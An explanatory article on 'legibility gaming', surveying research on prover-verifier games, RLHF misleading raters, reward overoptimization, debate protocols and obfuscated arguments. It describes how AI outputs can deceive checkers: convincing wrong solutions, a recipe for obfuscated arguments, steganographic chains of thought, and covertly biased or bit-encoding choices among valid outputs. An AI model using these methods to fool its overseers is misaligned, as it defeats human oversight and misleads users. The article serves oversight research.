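# Legibility gaming: AI outputs optimized to look checkable while hiding flaws

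## What it means for an AI output to look checkable

Legibility gaming is optimization, deliberate or not, that makes the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system look checkable without making their flaws easier to find. An output is legible to a checker when the checker can tell from it whether it is correct. The checker is whoever or whatever does the judging: a person, a computer program or another AI model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a study from the company OpenAI, compare legible outputs to the written opinions of courts, which set out the reasons for a ruling. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

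People ask for legible outputs because the checker is often weaker than the system being checked. A programmer may have ten minutes to review code that would take a day to write, and a patient who reads a diagnosis lacks the training to reproduce it. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on giving weaker overseers more computing resources, or having capable systems debate in front of them, and cautions that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. So for now, much of the checking is presumably done by a person or a model reading the output and any explanation that comes with it.

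That explanation is often a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Writing one tends to improve the model's accuracy, and the text also serves as a justification, but readers may not be able to follow it. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on grade-school math and rewarded only correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, while the answers stayed correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimized solutions as when judging less optimized ones. Training a model for both checkability and correctness makes it less accurate than training for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax.

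Legibility also depends on who is checking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) accounts for this by giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning to continue and counting the weaker model's success toward the legibility of the reasoning. A proof that a number theorist can check in an afternoon may be opaque to an undergraduate, however tidily it is formatted.

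### Correct, easy to check, easy to believe

Whether an output is correct depends only on the output and the facts, so a proof is valid or invalid no matter who reads it. Whether an output is easy to check also depends on the particular checker, who should end up accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong (theorists call the formal versions of these requirements completeness and soundness). Whether it looks easy to check depends on the checker's impression. In most people's experience, numbered steps, quotations and a confident tone come with careful work, but a wrong answer can have all of them.

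In one of OpenAI's sample problems, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. A model that OpenAI had rewarded for wrong but convincing solutions wrote a tidy derivation in which Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses five where the problem gives three, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error. Anyone who rereads this short problem will find it in seconds, but the same kind of error in a long proof or a large program could easily survive a review.

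Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure ease of checking separately from accuracy in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Their raters judged answers with and without the model's justification. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the verdict without the justification was right. They then averaged the raters' accuracy with the justification across the groups, weighting each group equally. This weighting prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting everything. If a model is right on 90% of questions, such a rater is also right 90% of the time without catching any errors, but gets only 0.5 on the balanced score, the same as guessing.

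Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, and the loss was concentrated in the wrong answers. Training had a similar effect. For Tulu 3.1, a small open model, Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong math answers that raters had accepted as correct when they saw the answer alone. Seeing the justification led raters to the right verdict in about 72% of these cases before a stage of training on preferences between answers, and in 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all justifications more fluent and so removed cues that would have exposed the wrong ones. This is plausible, but most of the raters were language models. The human part of the study had 19 students and 40 problems, and the students did slightly worse with justifications (80.9% accuracy) than without them (83.6%).

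Several experiments suggest that explanations may not help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones, though larger questions about human readers remain open. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But the effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell the two apart. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It tested which of 57 features of AI explanations in a question-answering game predicted a correct answer and which predicted that players would choose the explanation. Coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question, as rated by a language model, strongly predicted correctness, while players' choices were associated with quotations and word overlap.

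Supporting material can still be useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, summarizes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations of sources were associated with less overreliance. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that some tools help users verify answers, although an explanation written by a model made users trust the AI more. Supporting material seems to be useful when it gives people something to check the answer against.

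### How a check selects for whatever passes it

Much of the pressure on outputs comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that RLHF can easily conflate: whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and how high the reward model scores it. Training directly optimizes only the score. Human raters in a hurry tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model that imitates them learns the same tendency. Training can then raise both score and approval without making outputs more correct.

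Wen and colleagues' experiment may not show this happening under ordinary conditions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of the reported effect may come from faults in the set-up, such as stories cut so short that the model usually could not have worked out the answers. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

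That claim rests on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

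Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The regressional one is ordinary statistics. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then an output that scores x points above average has an expected quality advantage of only

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any lead in the score is luck. Choosing by score still picks better outputs on average, but they are better by less than the difference in scores.

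Extremal effects are worse, because selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that thorough answers tend to be accurate, but that pattern is little help once training produces answers that look far more thorough than any of those. Causal effects come from an intervention by whoever uses the measure. If careful writers happen to number their steps, a developer who forces every output into numbered steps adds only the appearance of care. Only the adversarial mechanism requires another agent with its own aims, so legibility gaming can occur without any intent in the model.

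Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provide a case where intent hardly comes into it. Human labels are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained other, smaller reward models to imitate it. In the simplest version of the experiment, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the imitation picks the one it scores highest. The language model itself never changes and has no opportunity to learn how to please anyone. Yet as the selection grew stronger, the quality of the chosen answers, as the large reward model scored it, first rose and then fell. The results fit the curve

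R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in quality and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output (formally, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). The constants α and β depend on the imitation, including its size and the amount of data behind it. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and past that point a stricter selection by the imperfect check makes the answers worse.

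Gao and colleagues point out that a regressional effect with well-behaved noise could not have produced the fall. Either the noise was of another kind or a further mechanism was at work. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that over-optimizing a measure can be useless for the true goal or harmful to it, depending on the tails of the distribution, that is, on how often the measure is very wrong. What the tails look like for a real checker faced with a strong model is an empirical question, which Gao and colleagues' experiment cannot settle because its standard of truth was itself a model.

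### A worked example

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 600 of them correct, and its checker accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones. That 20% is the checker's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Now suppose that optimizing against the checker raises this rate to 60% and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
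| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| Acceptance rate | 65% | 81% |
| Correct share of accepted outputs | about 88% | about 70% |

The system is exactly as good at its task as before, but its higher acceptance rate makes it look markedly better. A user who relies on accepted outputs now gets a wrong one about three times in ten, up from one in eight. To make accepted outputs as reliable as they were, the system would have to get about 82% of its answers right instead of 60%. Accepted outputs can therefore become less trustworthy even when the system's accuracy improves. The checker's verdicts alone do not reveal this, because computing a false positive rate requires a set of known correct answers to compare them with.

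### Three forms of legibility gaming

The example is a wrong output made convincing. This is the most familiar form of legibility gaming and the easiest for experimenters to count. It includes the derivation that puts Shawna's father at 75, and a program that passes the few tests a reviewer is likely to run but fails others.

Another form is readable text that carries hidden content, even though the answer may be correct. A chain of thought might read as plain English while its word choices encode something else (steganography), or it might misrepresent the computation that produced the answer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers requiring chains of thought to stay legible and notes that this would create an incentive to train them directly to look like clean English. It is unclear whether the resulting text would still accurately reflect the reasoning.

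In the remaining form, the output is valid but the model chose it for undisclosed reasons. Suppose someone asks a model for a software library that meets a specification, and five libraries do. The model recommends one, and the checker correctly confirms that it meets the specification. If the model consistently favors a particular vendor, checking that single recommendation for correctness will not reveal the bias, because the problem lies in the choice among the five. A low false positive rate does not protect against such a choice, or against hidden content in a correct answer.

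### What the evidence can show

Evidence about legibility gaming comes from theory, training experiments, tests of checkers and observation of deployed systems. A theorem can establish what a limited checker can guarantee against every strategy of a stronger system, including strategies nobody has thought of, but only under assumptions that real neural networks rarely satisfy exactly. Training experiments can show cause and effect because researchers compare a model's outputs before and after rewarding it in a certain way. These experiments usually need an answer key, which favors tasks like school mathematics. A fault in the set-up can also produce the behavior under study, as the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment illustrates.

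In tests of checkers, researchers show people or models correct and flawed outputs and count the checkers' mistakes. These tests can establish that a weakness exists, but not whether training would lead a model to exploit it. Observing deployed systems is more realistic because the outputs come from actual work under actual incentives. However, it is a poor way to establish causes, and its counts are hard to interpret because they include only cases where somebody eventually noticed the flaw, and so miss the most successful legibility gaming.

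## What theory promises a weak checker

A checker can sometimes use a prover it has no reason to trust to confirm something it could never have worked out alone. Suppose a color-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she did. If the colors differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she has very good reason to believe him, even though she still cannot see the colors.

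In an interactive proof, a checker questions a prover to decide whether a claim is true. The checker must accept true claims (completeness) and reject false ones (soundness). Soundness must hold against any prover, however clever, except with a tiny probability. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) cites a theorem about checkers that run in polynomial time, which means that their running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. By questioning an all-powerful prover, such a checker can verify any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long to run.

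Results like this hold for exactly stated mathematical problems and for checking procedures that somebody designed and proved correct. When a language model writes a solution in English, the checker is a person or another trained model, and nobody has a full list of its weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues applied the two requirements to this setting.

### Completeness and soundness for language models

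In their version, a prover π is a model that receives a problem x and writes a solution π(x), consisting of some reasoning and a final answer. The verifier v, a checker that is itself a trained model, reads both and returns a score between 0 and 1. The function correct(x, z) equals 1 if the final answer in solution z matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. The prover comes from a family H of models, and it counts as checkable by v if two conditions hold:

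- **Completeness:** for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness and completeness are of little use separately, because a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything and complete by accepting everything. Completeness concerns a single prover, but soundness must hold for every prover in the family, including any trained to deceive. Soundness is therefore much harder to test, since a verifier that has rejected a thousand wrong solutions may still accept the next one.

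Neural networks are unlikely to meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for approximate versions. They want a prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions, and a low false positive rate on wrong solutions that an adversary produced with limited optimization.

The two conditions don't require the verifier to use the reasoning. A verifier that could solve every problem by itself could satisfy both by comparing final answers and ignoring the rest of the text. We can learn something about legibility from the conditions only if the verifier is too weak to do this, and Kirchner and colleagues assume that it is.

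### The game and its equilibrium

To obtain such a pair, they set up a game. One language model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover it writes h(x), which should be correct and convincing, and as the sneaky prover it writes s(x), which should be wrong and convincing. The verifier's reward is

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), correct(x, s(x)))].

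Here E is the average over problems, and ℓ is a loss that is zero when the score equals the true correctness and positive otherwise. The verifier does best by scoring both provers accurately. The provers' joint reward is

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − correct(x, s(x)))].

The second argument of r is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. Kirchner and colleagues require that any solution that fits the role receive a higher reward than any that does not, regardless of the verifier's scores. Among solutions that fit, a higher score must bring a higher reward. A sneaky prover therefore receives more reward for an incorrect solution with a score of 0 than for a correct one with a score of 1, and still more for an incorrect solution with a higher score. Rewarding a model with the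 verifier's score alone, which is roughly what RLHF does with a reward model, violates the first requirement because a correct and an incorrect solution with equal scores would receive the same reward.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium of this game. The leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that the follower will see it and respond as well as possible. In a verifier-leading equilibrium, the verifier commits first, much as a tax authority publishes its audit rules before taxpayers decide what to report.

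The order matters because, if the provers committed first, the verifier would only have to judge the solutions they had already given, and could do so with a rule that a slightly different deceiver would defeat. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game from 2021 work by Cem Anil and colleagues, who proved that some arrangements of it lead to more desirable equilibria than others.

Theorem 1 assumes that H contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Under that assumption, the existence of a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

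Suppose first that a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy the two conditions. The helpful prover's solutions are all correct and have the top score, so it cannot do better. Every wrong solution scores 0, so the sneaky prover does equally well with any of them, and a correct solution would earn it a lower reward. The verifier makes no errors on either prover's solutions, so it cannot improve. This is an equilibrium because none of the three can gain by changing strategy.

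At an equilibrium, the verifier's loss must be zero, because it could have chosen to score every possible solution correctly. The helpful prover must answer every problem correctly, because it could get a higher reward by replacing any wrong solution with a correct one. The verifier, having no loss, gives each of these solutions a 1. No wrong solution to any problem can score above 0. If one did, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by switching to it, whether its current solution is correct or is wrong and scores 0, and this cannot happen at an equilibrium. An equilibrium therefore means, in effect, that the sneaky prover has searched every possible text for a wrong solution that fools the verifier and found none.

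### Where the assumptions fail

That search is exhaustive only because the prover can be any mapping. Such a prover can change its solution to one problem without changing the others, and it can produce any text, however hard to find. A neural network cannot do either, because training it on one problem changes its behavior on others, and some convincing wrong solutions will be beyond its abilities. A sneaky prover that has run out of successful deceptions may therefore have missed many that someone else could find. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models, which are also probabilistic, do not match the assumption.

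A less obvious gap is that the proof places no limit on the verifier's abilities and relies on the verifier being able to score everything correctly. A weak verifier may be unable to do this, and the game can then settle into an equilibrium in which the verifier does as well as it can but still accepts some wrong solutions. Theorem 1 therefore shows that these rewards favor a reliable verifier if training could produce one, but not how weak a verifier can be and still be reliable.

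Even when a good equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. Kirchner and colleagues cannot guarantee that neural networks will find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently, so they settle for an approximate local one, in which small changes no longer help either player. A sneaky prover that specializes in arithmetic slips might then gain nothing by varying them, but could still fool the checker with a different trick, such as misreading the question. In their experiments, training worked better with a reward that partly violated the theorem's requirements than with one that met them.

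Kirchner and colleagues also define soundness only for provers from the same family as the helpful one. They reason that a user needs to know whether to trust the kind of model supplying the answers, with its particular size, architecture and training. That is sensible for a company checking its own model, but it leaves out a larger successor, a competitor's system and a person who edits the text afterwards. Even within the family, the researchers know of no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover.

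The definition of "correct" is also narrow, because it covers only the final answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, although the method is nonsense. Soundness doesn't require the verifier to reject this solution, and completeness requires the verifier to accept it if the helpful prover writes it. A derivation that is flawless except for a copying slip in the last line counts as wrong. This may matter little in grade-school math, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number, but on a yes-or-no question a worthless argument will reach the right answer about half the time.

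Finally, both players' rewards depend on an answer key, which usually doesn't exist for the questions where people most want a capable model's help.

### Debate and the obfuscated argument

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, replaces the answer key with an opponent. Two equally capable models argue before a human judge, repeatedly narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation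 describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up which version is installed, without having to understand the whole program.

The 2018 debate proposal included a proof that a judge with polynomial running time could use debate to supervise any problem solvable in polynomial memory, the same class that a single all-powerful prover can handle. Later work extended the result to problems whose proofs are exponentially long, provided that each debater can question a saved copy of its opponent about what an earlier statement meant. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any flaw.

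*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which actual people played the game. Debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were paid workers who had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them. Dishonest debaters quickly found ways to cheat, such as avoiding precise answers, or making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to block these tactics, but no change stopped dishonest debaters from using what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

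Their recipe starts with the answer a debater has to defend. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the other side grants it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those two points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

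Formal logic makes the trick exact. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. To defend F, the dishonest debater makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, by the usual convention that an "if" statement with a false condition is true. If A is true, claim 2 is false. The debater can then pick another uncertain statement B and defend claim 1 by asserting "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". Claim 2 splits in the same way using another statement C. Of the resulting four claims, exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, only one of them is false, and the debater who built the argument has no better idea than anyone else which one it is.

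A judge who has time to check 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument with one flawed step has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. In the other 98% of cases, every step the judge checks is correct, although the conclusion is false. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw. If 100 of the steps were flawed, checking 20 would turn up at least one about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate can be relied on for arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong.

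### Why the honest side cannot point to the flaw

An honest debater may be certain that a conclusion is false without being able to refute any step of the argument for it. The standard example, from cryptography, is the product of two very large prime numbers. A fast test can show that this number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to find them. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert separately that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to identify which.

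Barnes and Christiano doubt that this case would defeat a judge, because a proof that the test works looks very different from a long list of ranges. They found no such difference in physics. In one of their argument trees, "yes" answers to two subquestions are supposed to imply the answer "It speeds up", and each subquestion rests on others below it. The mistake could have been in either half of the tree, and there seemed to be no way to find it without inspecting every node. One reader remarked that, in a debate about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater had doubted every component equally, as someone would who knew only that the claim was false.

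An honest argument can look much the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano published one honest argument tree for comparison. Less than half of the argument took up about 30 nodes, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest opponent can always respond to such an argument by insisting that it contains an error somewhere.

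Honest debaters cannot always explain how they know something, because an expert's confidence often comes from experience. A physicist, for example, may sense that one approach to a problem will turn messy and another will not. An argument that a layperson can check step by step cannot rely on such intuitions, so it becomes long and its structure no longer matches the expert's knowledge. The expert may then be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

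The human debates show that the tactic exists. Barnes and Christiano published examples rather than success rates, and when a reader asked whether other experts had seen the transcripts, the answer was "Not systematically". Perhaps better physicists would have found the flaws, or better debaters would have made stronger honest arguments. The theoretical point does not depend on this. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions whose whole argument is short enough for a debater to write out, which takes away most of what made debate attractive.

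Obfuscated arguments are an extreme case of a wrong output made convincing, since each step is easy to check but the whole is nearly impossible to check. Even a candid debater would not know where the flaw is, so these arguments do not fit the usual picture of a prover hiding something.

### Prover-estimator debate

One solution, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is for the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that a human could judge, instead of narrowing the dispute. An honest debater can then always win efficiently, but only on problems where the full argument is of manageable length. In the code-review example, the first model would have to document every part of the program in advance.

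Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the narrowing and shift the burden of finding the error. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, does not have to refute any of them and only states how likely each one is. Alice must then show that his probabilities are wrong. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
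2. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, that is, a probability for every combination of true and false.
4. A random draw from this distribution fixes which subclaims count as true for the moment, and so whether the current claim would hold. Alice gains if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other.
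5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes.
6. At the bottom, a human judges the last claim directly, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. In round k, counting down from d to 0, her reward is

r^k · a · (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim, the outcome is 1 or 0, and a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The ratio r is below 1, so the stakes rise as k falls.

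Suppose Alice falsely answers yes and supports this with ten subclaims that would all have to hold. One of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob does know that the answer is no, so he puts the probability of yes at 0. He then states that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with equal probability for each. This is consistent with his 0, because the main claim fails if any subclaim is false. Alice has to choose a subclaim, and Bob's probability that it is true is 0.9. If she says that this is too low and the human then judges the subclaim, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice therefore gains nothing on average, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw.

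In general, Bob needs only probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist. They start Bob with uniform guesses, look for any test within Alice's abilities that would expose them, correct the guesses accordingly, and repeat. The number of corrections has an upper limit, which also limits how much more computation Bob needs than Alice.

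### Stability and the guarantees

A dishonest Bob can use the same strategy. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice is honest. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give the main claim a probability of 0. His error on the main claim is as large as possible, but his error on each subclaim is only 0.1. At the next level, he can reduce it to 0.01. Alice can catch him only in an error too small to make up for the original lie.

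Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main claim has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If the main claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Their contrasting example is the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4.

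The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, so that the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and one late exposure outweighs everything Bob gained earlier. This yields two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob with limited extra computation who holds her average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that more computation can shrink.

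Soundness does not require stability, so Bob can keep Alice from profiting by a lie even when her argument is unstable. A second theorem combines the two results for an equilibrium in which Alice leads, because the construction of Bob works only against a fixed Alice. This order is the reverse of the one in Kirchner and colleagues' game. At such an equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

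Prover-estimator debate can greatly improve on random search. If an argument has three levels with ten subclaims at each, it has 1,000 final claims, and a debater who chooses a subclaim at random at each level would catch a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates to provide a useful training signal, which is 4^3 = 64 if ρ is 4. If every subclaim must hold, ρ is 10 and the number rises to 1,000, the same as for random search.

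These guarantees have demanding conditions. In the 95% version of the second theorem (ε = 0.01), with ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice's knowledge of the subclaims can fail on at most about one question in 25,600, and the same limit applies to the stability of her arguments. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step must have very few. The guarantees also hold only on average over questions, so they don't ensure that any single verdict is correct.

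The corrections that produce Bob's probabilities require access to the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure. They have shown that a good Bob of modest size exists, but training still has to find him. Their first version also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The last three of the paper's six authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

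### Does the original difficulty remain?

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the first version on the AI Alignment Forum, in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In her view, the difficulty had always been completeness, because a judge cannot tell a long honest argument from a long obfuscated one. Nobody had disputed that the judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also throws out the honest ones. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

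Irving replied that he agreed with her assessment. The revised paper also concedes that if the only arguments Alice can find for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Both sides therefore accept that the protocol achieves soundness by rejecting some true answers, but they do not know how many of those answers would be worth having.

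There is some reason for optimism, because Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence behind them, and much of science and law depends on such evidence. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But independence is hard to judge. Three experiments may agree because they share a faulty instrument, and a layperson would be unlikely to notice. Some knowledge may also have no suitable argument. Barnes cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model may know what a sentence means but be unable to justify its translation to somebody who doesn't speak the language. Mathematical proofs fit the protocol badly because every step must hold, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters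 might have to supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims.

The discussion also brought out two assumptions about the participants. The first is that the human verdict that settles the debate is right. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people systematically rated claims with a negative tone as improbable, and Irving called such bias "a big issue". The second is that Bob knows what Alice knows. Irving explained that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob could not rebut. This assumption is a weak point of debate in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to proofs with a single prover because it may be unrealistic to expect equally able debaters, one of them truthful.

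Whether training finds the honest equilibrium is an empirical question that researchers have barely begun to study. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first end-to-end version of prover-estimator debate, using reinforcement learning with a language model on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, their paper is about misaligned incentives in such games.

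Even a protocol that worked exactly as proved would control only whether Alice's answers are correct. She may have many valid ways to break a claim into subclaims, and she gets the same reward for any that serve her equally well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope later protocols will address several problems, including the possibility that debaters could hide information in the subclaims.

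## Choosing which valid output to show

When a request has more than one correct answer, the system can choose which one to show, even if the checker never makes a mistake. A theorem can have many proofs, and a dataset can support many defensible analyses.

### The counting argument

If N outputs would pass the check, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ N bits of information. With eight acceptable outputs, a sender and a receiver could number them from 000 to 111, so that each choice conveys three bits. A proof with ten lemmas that can appear in any order has 10! = 3,628,800 valid arrangements, so the order alone can carry almost 22 bits, enough to spell a four-letter word. A hundred such proofs could carry about 270 characters of ordinary text.

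Stricter checking reduces this capacity slowly, because removing each bit requires halving the number of acceptable outputs. A rule that rejected 99.9% of correct outputs would remove only about ten bits. The capacity reaches zero only when a single output is acceptable.

The formula gives an upper limit. Sending a message this way, like hiding one in the wording of a text, requires a receiver who knows the code, but steering a reader does not. In the earlier example of five suitable software libraries, the model has only about 2.3 bits of freedom, which is enough to favor one vendor. The harm depends on what is at stake, and even a choice between two valid options can decide a large contract.

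### Christiano's canonical proof

Paul Christiano described the problem years before he worked on debate. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), he imagines a brilliant but hostile genie in a bottle. Its owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and a program called the filter inspects the genie's messages before anyone reads them. The filter can block every invalid proof, but a valid proof might still contain an encoded threat, or something that tricks the reader into giving the genie more influence.

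His remedy is to let out one bit at a time. The owner asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, using a new genie for each question. The genie gives its proof to the filter, which reports only "yes" or "no". The owner frees any genie that supplies a valid proof and destroys any that does not. Once the owner knows the length, he works out the proof digit by digit, asking whether there is one that begins with 0, then one that begins with 00, and so on.

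Suppose the shortest valid proofs, written in binary, are 0110, 1010 and 1011. Honest genies will lead the owner to 0110, the earliest in dictionary order. To make the owner read 1011 instead, one genie would have to withhold a proof beginning with 0 and another would have to withhold 1010, each giving up its own release. No genie can fake a "yes", because the filter has to see a proof first. If every genie cares most about its own release, no genie gets to choose the proof, and the owner reads the earliest in dictionary order of the shortest proofs they could find.

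This takes about two questions per digit. Christiano mentions a cleverer method that would need about 80 questions for a trillion-digit proof, although the filter would have to release a whole message at the last step. A less obvious drawback is that the shortest proof of a hard theorem is likely to be extremely terse, which suits a program but not a human reader.

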